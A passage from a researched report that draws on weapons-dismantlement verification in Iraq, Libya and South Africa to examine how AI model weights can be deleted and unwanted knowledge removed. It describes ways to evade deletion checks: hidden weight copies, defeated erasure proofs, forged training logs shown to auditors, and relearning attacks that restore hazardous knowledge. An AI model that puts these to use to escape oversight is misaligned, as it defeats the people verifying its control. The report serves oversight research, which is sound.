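South Africa also kept hundreds of kilograms of the uranium, under inspection, and used it for reactor fuel and medical isotopes. The conclusion therefore depends on inspectors continuing to watch that uranium, and doesn't cover the country's other weapons programmes. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out that there was no international verification that the chemical and biological programmes had ended.

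### Iraq destroys its weapons without witnesses

After Iraq was defeated in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their removal or destruction. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of everything except the nuclear programme, which the IAEA handled. Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what inspectors already knew.

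That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons. It blew up missiles and chemical munitions and disposed of biological agents with no inspectors present and without keeping full records. In 1992 it admitted to destroying the missiles and chemical munitions, but until 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme. After admitting to the programme, it had to prove that it had destroyed the biological agents.

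UNSCOM dug up the places where Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons, counted the fragments and compared them with Iraqi papers and suppliers' records. This worked well for missiles because they leave engine parts in the ground, some with serial numbers, and the seller knows how many it delivered. UNSCOM eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 missiles the Soviet Union had supplied. Inspectors had the same advantage with the centrifuges Iraq wanted for enriching uranium. Kelley says specialists looked for the serial numbers of manufacturing machines they knew Iraq had received.

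It worked much less well for liquids. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it in 1991. As with the traces in Syria's containers, soil samples couldn't show how much anthrax there had been. The inspectors also couldn't be sure how much Iraq had made.

Inspectors needed documents where the wreckage was inconclusive. In September 1991 a nuclear team with many Arabic speakers raided two office buildings in Baghdad before dawn. Iraqi officials took back the papers from the first building. At the second, the team refused to surrender what it had found, and the two sides faced each other in the car park for days until Iraq gave way. Two progress reports from the weapons programme guided inspections for years. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the military side of the nuclear programme, defected to Jordan, and Iraq decided it might as well release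 papers it had been withholding.

New documents could also widen the gaps. An Iraqi air force document suggested that the country had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, 6,500 fewer than Iraq had declared. Those 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent.

| Item | Iraq's account | What inspectors could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet-supplied missiles | All 819 used or destroyed | The fate of 817 |
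| Chemical bombs, 1983–88 | 19,500 used | A document that put the number at 13,000 |
| Anthrax | About 8,500 litres made, all destroyed in 1991 | Neither the amount made nor the amount destroyed |

The inspectors lost some evidence themselves by hurrying to destroy what they found. They expected the work to take as little as 90 days and feared that someone might stop it early. Kelley regrets that they broke up carbon-fibre centrifuge rotors before anyone had studied how the Iraqi designs developed, and blew up buildings without learning what the experiments inside had achieved.

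### From "unaccounted for" to "still held"

UNSCOM left Iraq in 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, arrived in November 2002 under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix and carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. It found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpile. Iraq cooperated much more than before and dug up more remains of bombs it had destroyed in 1991. The IAEA's team found no nuclear programme.

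Blix still listed the bombs and the anthrax as unaccounted for, but in February 2003 he warned the Security Council against jumping to the conclusion that they existed. American and British leaders cited the missing quantities in their case for war, and the invasion began in March.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, then searched the country with no government to obstruct it. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile the same year, and apparently destroyed its biological weapons soon after. It found a small number of old chemical munitions but no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making them. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended.

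So most of what was "unaccounted for" had probably been gone for over a decade. The phrase means that a country made, or might have made, more than inspectors know it used or destroyed. The difference could be hidden in a bunker, or it could have been destroyed and buried without records. It could also be an accounting error, if someone overstated production or miscounted the bombs dropped in a war.

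A gap in the records is weak evidence of hidden weapons if it would probably exist whether the weapons were hidden or destroyed. Suppose an analyst thinks Iraq is equally likely to have hidden its weapons or to have destroyed them in secret and kept poor records. She puts the chance of a gap like this at 95% if Iraq hid them and 90% if it destroyed them. On learning of the gap, she should raise her estimate that Iraq hid them from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

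If an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq was hiding an anthrax stockpile, and inspections had a 60% chance of finding one if it existed, then finding nothing should have lowered her estimate to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or about 29%. She might reasonably dispute the 60%, since Iraq is a large country and anthrax is easy to hide, but the result should still lower her estimate.

People had reasons to believe the weapons existed. Iraq had lied about its biological programme for four years, and it had an obvious motive to hide weapons. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam also wanted Iran to believe he might still have them, so he had a reason to appear to be hiding weapons even if he had none.

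Putting the burden of proof on Iraq was also fair, as the NRC does with the owner of a former nuclear site. But the burden of proof only decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If a site fails because the owner took too few samples, that doesn't show it is contaminated, and the usual response is to take more samples. Iraq's failure to prove its case was a good reason to continue inspections and sanctions, but it was weak evidence that Iraq had 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

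Having witnesses to the destruction in 1991 would have been the best way to prevent the mistake. Iraq could also have filmed the destruction, kept samples from each batch and left the wreckage where it lay. Without this evidence, inspectors and governments could still have listed every explanation for each gap and what evidence would distinguish them. They could also have asked how much of the missing material would still work. Some of Iraq's nerve agent was impure and decayed quickly, so a tonne made in the 1980s might have been of little military use by 2003.

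According to Kelley, inspectors wrongly accused Iraq of some nuclear activities after samples became contaminated at the IAEA itself. In early 2003 inspectors seized a large cache of records from Iraqi trading companies. The records undermined claims that Iraq had an active nuclear programme, but the invasion went ahead.

### Libya hands over its equipment

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. A smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had sold Libya centrifuge equipment and supplied drawings and instructions for a nuclear bomb. Two inspectors with security clearances from nuclear-armed states read the drawings, then looked for workshops that could have made the parts.

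The United States flew about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents out of Libya in January 2004, and more followed by sea. South Africa had kept its enriched uranium, but Libya wasn't trusted to keep even a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Removing everything greatly simplifies verification because inspectors don't have to keep checking that the equipment is not back in use, but it works only for what the country reveals.

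Libya also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,500 empty bombs, and crushed the bombs with bulldozers in front of inspectors. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported several hundred munitions filled with mustard, mostly artillery shells, that Gaddafi's government had kept without declaring.

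Cooperation gives inspectors access, but it doesn't replace a search. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years and turned out to have destroyed its stockpile. Libya had hidden some of its weapons, even though it won praise for cooperating. In Libya, as later in Syria, a change of government exposed what the old government had left out of its declaration.

### Destroying the bomb designs

People other than Khan's customers also had his designs. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco had worked for the network, and Swiss investigators seized their files, which included plans for nuclear weapons. The Swiss government concluded that it shouldn't keep such plans and that they might fall into the wrong hands, so officials destroyed the files in early 2008 under IAEA supervision.

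In 2009 the Swiss government disclosed that copies of the files had turned up in the federal prosecutors' archives. Prosecutors, experts and judges all need to read the evidence, so investigations produce copies. The IAEA's supervision was good evidence that the Swiss had destroyed the files they presented, but nobody seems to have had a complete list of who had copied them. Switzerland also could not destroy copies held by other members of the network.

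Critics rightly objected that the government had destroyed evidence it needed to prosecute the Tinners. With hindsight, it would have been better to trace the copies while investigators could still compare them with the originals, and then destroy copies and originals together.

Even a careful government can release weapons design information by accident. The US Army published part of a draft Iraqi declaration online, and the IAEA's Iraq office asked the Army to take it down because it contained sensitive information about bomb design. Kelley says it isn't clear how many people had already viewed or copied the document.

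### Can a country forget how to build a bomb?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the view that nobody can really give up nuclear weapons when designs are so hard to destroy. They interviewed American weapons designers and argued that much of what a designer knows is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and from colleagues and can't fully write it down.

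For nuclear weapons designers, such knowledge includes how to judge whether a computer model is close enough to reality to trust. They used to develop this judgment by predicting the result of a test explosion, seeing how wrong they were and asking an older colleague why. If a country stopped designing and testing weapons, the people with this judgment would retire and die. The drawings might survive, but a new generation would have to reinvent part of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in this sense be uninvented.

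They also cited history as evidence that drawings and explanations are not enough to build a bomb quickly. Soviet scientists had detailed intelligence about the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had worked on it at Los Alamos, yet the Soviet Union took until 1949 to test its own and Britain took until 1952. The comparison is rough, though, because much of the delay came from building the reactors and plants that made the plutonium.

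A later state could, however, rebuild the knowledge faster or with far fewer people. It knows from the start that a bomb will work, which the Americans didn't. It can also use published physics, modern computers and commercial machine tools, so equipment now does some of the work that once took a craftsman's skill.

South Africa's history suggests that both a shortage of material and work on the weapon itself can delay a programme. Its fairly small programme won approval for research in 1971 and had a simple bomb ready by mid-1977, except for the uranium core. It then had to wait until the second half of 1979 for enough enriched uranium. Its first fully qualified production weapon wasn't ready until August 1987. The IAEA attributes most of that later delay to rigorous safety and security testing, while Kelley blames a serious safety defect in the mechanical design.

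In 1979 the government moved the work from the Atomic Energy Board's scientists to Armscor, whose engineers understood manufacturing and reliability but, in Kelley's view, "did not understand physics". MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect roughly this when a project changes hands. Libya supports their argument less strongly because, although it had the drawings and never built a bomb, it also never had enough enriched uranium.

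How long rebuilding takes therefore depends on the kind of weapon a state wants. A crude device may take a few years to design, and a safe, deliverable weapon much longer. Either one requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large plants to produce and is much easier to monitor than people's knowledge, so inspectors have good reason to focus most of their effort on it. The IAEA ended its special monitoring of South Africa's old weapons sites and equipment in 2004, and Kelley thinks it unlikely that anyone would want to recreate the country's primitive bombs.

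Inspectors have tacit knowledge too. Everyone the IAEA sent to South Africa in 1993 has since retired, and many have died. The files are also gone, so Kelley considers the inspectors' experience almost irretrievably lost.

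## Deleting a whole model and all its copies

Suppose a court orders a company to destroy a 70-billion-weight language model it has trained. This is simpler than removing one ability from a model the company keeps, because nobody has to work out what the weights contain. The company only has to destroy every copy. But at two bytes per weight, the model is a 140 GB file, small enough to cross a 10-gigabit network link in under two minutes and to fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

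### Where the copies are

The company will have many files besides the finished model. During training it saves checkpoints, which are snapshots it can restart from if a machine fails, and the last few may be almost as good as the final version. Backup software copies some of these files to another building. The company loads the model onto hundreds of inference servers, the computers that run it for customers. It may also send the weights to a cloud provider or a research partner.

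Engineers also make altered versions. Quantizing a model means storing each weight less precisely. Using four bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks the file to 35 GB, and the model often works nearly as well. Fine-tuning means training the model further for a particular job, such as answering legal questions. The result may be a complete new file, or a small file of adjustments that does nothing without the original. Someone can also train a separate model on the original's answers, a process called distillation.

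| Copy | Does sanitizing the storage reach it? |
|---|---|
| Final file and checkpoints | Yes, if the company knows which drives hold them |
| Backups | Yes, though the same drives or tapes may hold data the company needs |
| Inference servers | Yes, if it covers every server's drives and memory |
| Partners' copies | Only if the partners do it |
| Quantized and fine-tuned versions | Yes, once somebody has recognised them as versions of the model |
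| Models trained on its answers | Yes, but only if the order covers them |
| Published weights | No, because strangers hold copies on their own machines |

A company can find exact copies of a model by comparing file hashes. This misses quantized versions, because changing the weights changes the hash. Distilled models are even harder to find, since they may contain none of the original's weights despite having learned many of its abilities. Whoever writes the deletion order has to decide whether it covers distilled models.

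### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models built on data they obtained or used improperly. In an earlier settlement with Google and YouTube over children's privacy, it let the companies keep algorithms trained on the disputed data, according to the law firm Weil. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the deletion orders to the case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

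The case with the fullest public record concerns Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, then turned it on automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

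Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, the company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with Ever users' biometric data. That wording would cover a quantized or fine-tuned version. It is less clear whether it would cover a new model trained on other people's photos with labels generated by the old one.

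The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand records, interview willing staff, and send people posing as customers, but the order didn't require an independent assessor. The order also let the company keep anything it had another legal duty to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, as long as it told the FTC what it had kept and confirmed the deletion once that duty ended. This exception is sensible, given that the Swiss government later found copies of the Tinners' bomb designs in its prosecutors' archives.

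Everalbum renamed itself Paravision and filed a compliance report in May 2022. The report covers the deletions in one sentence, which states that the company submitted the required statements on time. It doesn't give the number of models or the deletion method, or mention any outside check, though the separate statements may have contained more detail. Paravision also declared that the technology it sells was not trained on data from Ever. An auditor could have compared that claim with the training records.

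The threat of a perjury charge gives an executive a good reason not to lie. But an executive who doesn't know that an engineer still has a checkpoint can honestly swear that the company deleted every model.

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to a similar remedy. In February 2022, the government asked a California court to approve the settlement (U.S. Department of Justice, *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order*, 2022).

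The order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition on its customers, went further by covering copies held outside the company. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to swear that it had done so. Within 60 days, it also had to identify everyone else who had received this material, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation. Government bodies were exempt, so Rite Aid didn't have to ask a police force, for example, to delete any images it had received.

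Rite Aid's chief executive also had to certify every year that the company was following the order. The FTC required independent assessments of the company's information security programme, but not of the deletions. Having the same assessors check the deletions would have cost little more.

The FTC has since become less keen on this remedy. In July 2023 an FTC official called deleting algorithms a "significant part" of its enforcement strategy, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open, Law360 reported. In another sign of the change, the commission cancelled a 2024 order against the AI company Rytr, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC still orders companies to delete data, as it did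 in June 2026 after a breach exposed the details of more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its parent, Match. In 2014, OkCupid had given users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the settlement imposed no penalty and mainly banned the companies from misleading users about privacy. Its terms applied to OkCupid and Match, but Clarifai had the models.

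Clarifai deleted them anyway. On 7 April it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos, according to CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. Nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and hadn't shared the data with anyone. It did not answer questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them. After almost 12 years, an outsider would want to know whether Clarifai had built any of its current models from the old ones.

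### Destroying the keys and the drives

Cryptographic erase could remove hundreds of copies at once if the company encrypted the weights from the start and controls every copy of the key. The company could meet these conditions by encrypting each checkpoint when saving it and having every server request the key from one tightly guarded system.

Destroying the key doesn't delete copies of the weights that were saved unencrypted. A server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an engineer may have saved the decrypted file to investigate a fault, or somebody may have made a quantized version and stored it elsewhere. An outsider also can't easily confirm that no copy of the key remains.

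Physical destruction is easier to witness. If the company declares 2,000 drives, inspectors can record the serial numbers, seal the drives, follow them to a furnace and watch them melt. The resulting evidence is as good as the evidence for a burned SS-20. Checking drives that the company wants to reuse is more expensive. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls reading every physical block the most reliable way to confirm that flash memory is empty, but doesn't recommend it because it is too slow and costly.

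A company could copy model weights in two minutes on the night before an inspection, which was impossible with an SS-20 missile. The custody record for the drives therefore has to start when the company first saves the weights, and it has to cover network traffic as well as hardware. Inspectors could watch a data centre's outgoing connections much as they watched the gates at Votkinsk. If the company limited the connection to 10 megabits a second, sending out the 140 GB file would take about 31 hours, which would give inspectors a chance to notice. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card.

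Searching for undeclared copies is even less promising. Inspectors who check a small random sample of drives will probably miss a single hidden copy, as with the one bad box in the warehouse. Even if they open the right drive, they may not recognise the file, because encrypted weights look like random data. Syria's hidden bombs were recognisable as bombs, and a sarin container can hold traces for years, but copying a weights file to another drive need not leave any trace on the original.

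Unlike a hidden missile force, which also needs launchers and trained crews, a hidden weights file needs nothing else until someone wants to run it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, even a perfect search of the developer's buildings could not establish that every copy had been deleted.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A device can prove remotely that it has overwritten its memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed this for cheap sensors that might contain malicious software.

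In the simplest version, the verifier sends the sensor enough random data to fill all its writable memory, and the sensor sends the data back. If the sensor secretly keeps 1 KB of its old contents, it has no room for the last 1 KB of random data and would have to guess those 8,000 or so bits, which is practically impossible.

Sending everything back is slow, so the sensor can instead reply with a short code calculated from the data. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because a cheating sensor could calculate it as the data arrived and store almost none of the data. Perito and Tsudik use a calculation whose key is the last few bits of the random data. The sensor can't start until it has received everything, so it has to store everything first.

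They tested this on a sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the code took another 28 seconds with the fastest method. To save time, the sensor can use only some blocks of memory, which the verifier picks at random. In their example, 51 of 5,120 blocks hold hidden data and the sensor has to use 512. The chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − 51/5,120)⁵¹² ≈ 99.4%

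although the paper prints 99.94%.

The arithmetic would also work for a large server. On a machine with 10 TB of storage, a 140 GB weights file takes up 1.4% of the space, and a check of 512 random blocks would miss it less than once in 1,000 attempts. Filling the machine over a 10-gigabit link would take a little over two hours.

The assumptions are harder to meet. The verifier has to know exactly how much memory the device has, and its hardware must be unaltered. A solid-state drive with 124 GB in reserve, as in NIST's example, could hide three copies of the 35 GB version there. The device must also get no help during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, point out that a device can trivially defeat these protocols if another machine can do the work for it. They designed versions that work even when another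 machine helps, provided the connection between the two is relatively slow. Servers in a data centre have very fast connections to thousands of machines that could help, so an inspector would probably have to disconnect the server from the network first.

The newer protocols also don't prove that all of the memory was erased. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven protocols on three small devices, the largest with 440 KB of memory. In one of their examples, a protocol that limits a cheat's chance of success to 1 in 1,000 guarantees the erasure of only 90% of an 8 KB memory. If the same gap applied to the 10 TB server, it would leave room for seven full copies of the model. Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, because it isn't designed to stop someone from recovering data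 by examining the chips in a laboratory.

Even a flawless proof of erasure covers only one device at one time. A company could copy the weights to a second machine, erase the first, pass the test and copy the weights back the next day. Proofs of erasure could still be useful for returning rented servers or wiping a declared set of machines without destroying them.

### Tracking weights and chips under an agreement

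Governments might one day agree to limit or destroy certain models, and two proposals describe ways to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would have each party declare its model weights, its training code, and its training and usage data. The verifier would check that the declarations were correct and complete, for example by confirming that models and outputs had been generated as declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses more on hardware. It covers ways to locate AI chips and to confirm that known chips aren't being used for a large training run.

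A list of weights would help inspectors supervise the destruction of everything on it. To stop a developer from rewriting the list later, the agreement could require it to submit a hash of each weights file as soon as it saves the file, as with the warhead passports. But a developer that wanted to keep a secret copy would leave it off the list.

Developers would also object to showing anyone their weights, which are valuable and easy to steal. Giving an inspector a copy would create one more file to delete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore relies on technology that would let a developer demonstrate compliance without revealing the weights. Warhead inspectors face the same problem and have worked on it for decades, but no treaty has used their solutions.

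Tracking chips avoids some of these difficulties. Training a leading model or serving millions of users takes thousands of chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. That many chips are much easier to find than a file, just as plutonium is easier to monitor than an engineer's knowledge. If inspectors knew where nearly all the chips were, a hidden copy would be difficult to use on a large scale, and a developer that had kept its training data would struggle to train a replacement unnoticed.

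The main objection is that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The 35 GB version would fit in the memory of a single data-centre chip, so an agreement that tracked only large clusters would miss someone running it for a small group. Tracking every chip would mean accounting for those sold before the agreement began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses whether highly capable AI would make the verification methods ineffective.

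## Removing knowledge from a model that is kept

Suppose a developer wants to keep a model but remove what it has learned about making viruses more dangerous. The developer has to change part of the file instead of destroying it, and the rest has to keep working. Nobody can identify the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge.

Removing particular facts may not be enough either, because a model might work them out from related ones, much as a chemist can make mustard agent from thiodiglycol. A model can also stop giving the answers while its weights still hold most of what it needs to produce them. A tester can check for this with a relearning attack, which trains the altered model briefly on the unwanted subject and measures how quickly the ability returns.

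### How quickly hidden knowledge returns

Many of these tests use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. RMU, a well-known unlearning method from 2024, scrambles the model's internal signals when the model processes text on the unwanted subject.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on 11 altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model. After a modest amount of training, the RMU version regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy on the WMDP questions, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general abilities. Testing relearning alone would therefore have ranked the most damaged models highest.

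*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on a few examples from the forgotten subject, or a related one, fully restored the knowledge. Training on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa. A few biology texts can't teach a model much about cybersecurity, so the cybersecurity knowledge had probably never been removed.

Training on unrelated text didn't restore anything in that experiment. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid a different method, circuit breaking. A customer who adapts such a model for office work could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

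*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that removed knowledge returns because existing methods mostly change the strongest patterns in the model's internal signals, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to weaker patterns last longer, and a method that targets those patterns reduced the recovery. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than several older ones, but not as well as retraining without the data.

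A model's ordinary answers don't reveal whether knowledge remains in its weights, just as the black bars on a redacted PDF don't show whether the text beneath them is still in the file. In *BLADE* (2026), an AI judge scored how much of the material a model was meant to forget still came through in its answers (lower is better). The paper's new method scored 0.010, while seven others scored between 0.615 and 1.825. The new method still did worse after a relearning attack, which trains the model further to recover the material.

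Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how far a model's outputs can mislead about what knowledge it retains. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When the researchers trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

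This suggests a way to remove knowledge as well as a way to test for it. The developer suppresses the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model learns the wanted behaviour but doesn't inherit the old weights. To save computing time, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of replacing them entirely:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

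Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 restarts it from random weights. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage. In small tests on languages and arithmetic, the strongest setting matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much compute.

The results on a more realistic model were weaker. A 2-billion-weight model relearned the WMDP material more slowly after this treatment, but it scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model with too little data, only 0.015% as much as its original training used. That is plausible, but testing it would take a larger experiment, which still needs funding.

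### Keeping the knowledge out of the weights

O'Brien and colleagues removed the material before training. They compiled a list of specialist terms from 24,453 biology documents, and their strictest filter discarded any training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, including one on unfiltered data for comparison, and found that filtering caused no loss of unrelated abilities.

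The filtered models resisted attacks of up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text. Attackers had typically undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can cheaply run thousands more. They expect the training text to be the larger obstacle, since creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000. That obstacle would be much smaller for someone who already had the text.

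Filtering also can't stop a model from using missing information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Filtering also seems to suit precise scientific facts better than general behaviour such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from many sources.

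A filter has to recognise the dangerous documents, and whatever it misses goes into the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed confining chosen knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can later remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the idea further. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology:

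1. Before training, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology.
2. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, they let only the reserved weights change.
3. On a sample of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them.
4. On everything else, they trained normally.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

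Knowledge from unlabelled material also tended to end up in the reserved weights. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model's Spanish ability was about what normal training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would produce (0.7% of the unlabelled amount). If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained normally on all 144 million tokens.

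They then measured how much further training each Wikipedia model needed to match the biology knowledge of an unfiltered one:

| How they removed biology | Training steps to regain it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Stricter filter that also removed related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved weights set to zero | 350 | 92 million |

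The reserved weights did as well as the stricter filter, and the model kept more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It needed about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The models were tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well they predicted biology articles, not whether they could help someone do something dangerous.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts something similar with a model that has already learned the material. The model is divided into "experts", sections that handle different inputs, and the method moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can remove. Removing them still left 30.5–36.6 points of the WMDP biology score in the rest of the model, which a separate clean-up step then eliminated. A relearning test should concentrate on that clean-up, since it deals with knowledge the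 developer failed to separate.

### Why the final weights can't prove what happened

A developer might instead try to prove removal with its training records. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain how this can fail in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, using the example of a developer that claims to have retrained a model without one person's data.

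At each training step, the developer takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Suppose a weight is 5.0 and the batch has two examples, one of them Anna's. Her example would raise the weight by 3 and the other by 1, so the average is 2 and the weight becomes 7.0. Two other people's examples might raise it by 2.5 and 1.5, which also gives 7.0, so nobody can tell from the 7.0 whether the developer used Anna's data.

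A dishonest developer can exploit this without retraining anything. It goes through its training log, replaces each batch that includes Anna's example with one that has nearly the same effect, and gives the edited log to an auditor. The auditor recalculates each step and accepts it if

‖wₜ₊₁ − g(wₜ, x̃ₜ)‖ ≤ ε

Here wₜ and wₜ₊₁ are the recorded weights before and after the step, x̃ₜ is the substitute batch, and g is the training rule. The auditor has to allow a small error ε because different computers round numbers differently.

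Large batches make forgery easier because their averages are more alike. If the effects of single examples have variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b, so going from 100 examples to 10,000 makes the typical difference between batches ten times smaller. Thudi and colleagues found substitutes by trying random batches on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and the errors were around 0.000001 with large batches.

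The same weights can come from training with or without Anna's data, so a developer can't use them to prove that it left her data out. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is about the procedure it followed.

Later work suggests that a developer may find it hard to forge a whole log. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing forgeries are easy to detect because the substitutes don't match closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that suitable substitutes are very rare under fairly mild assumptions. A strict auditor may therefore catch a forged log, but neither result helps an auditor who has only the final weights.

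The argument also allows for other evidence, and Thudi and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs of the computation, combined with controls on where the data came from. Their argument concerns the history of the weights, not what someone can do with them. Two models with identical weights are equally dangerous and equally vulnerable to a relearning attack, even if their histories differ. An auditor who cares about dangerous abilities can test for them without knowing whose data went into training.

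### Proving that the developer ran a procedure

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a cryptographic proof that a developer retrained a model without chosen data. The developer commits to the full dataset, and the proof then masks out the data to be removed. The batches are selected using publicly checkable random numbers, so the developer can't pick convenient substitutes for the removed data. Another check flags any remaining example that affects the weights in nearly the same way as a removed one. How to handle a flagged example is still undecided, because it may belong to someone who wants it kept.

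The proof reveals neither the data nor the weights, but so far it works only on a very small scale. The network tested had a few dozen weights, while the models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment have 6.9 billion. Proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds for the small network, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 10,000 steps on that network would take about 2.6 hours.

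*ZK-APEX* (2025) proposes a narrower proof, showing that the developer applied an agreed unlearning step to weights it had already committed to. It explicitly excludes deletion of the old weights from its scope. Those weights must be deleted for another reason too. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that attackers can use the original and updated models together to reconstruct deleted data.

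These proofs correspond to what NIST calls verification. Even a perfect proof that someone ran RMU wouldn't show that it removed the knowledge, just as a record of degaussing an SSD wouldn't show that the data is gone, since degaussing doesn't erase flash memory. The developer would still need validation, which here means a relearning test. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) argues that, for privacy, test results are not enough without a formal guarantee. A certificate for a retained model needs both verification and validation, because a procedure may not work and a test may miss something.

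### Preparing for removal before training

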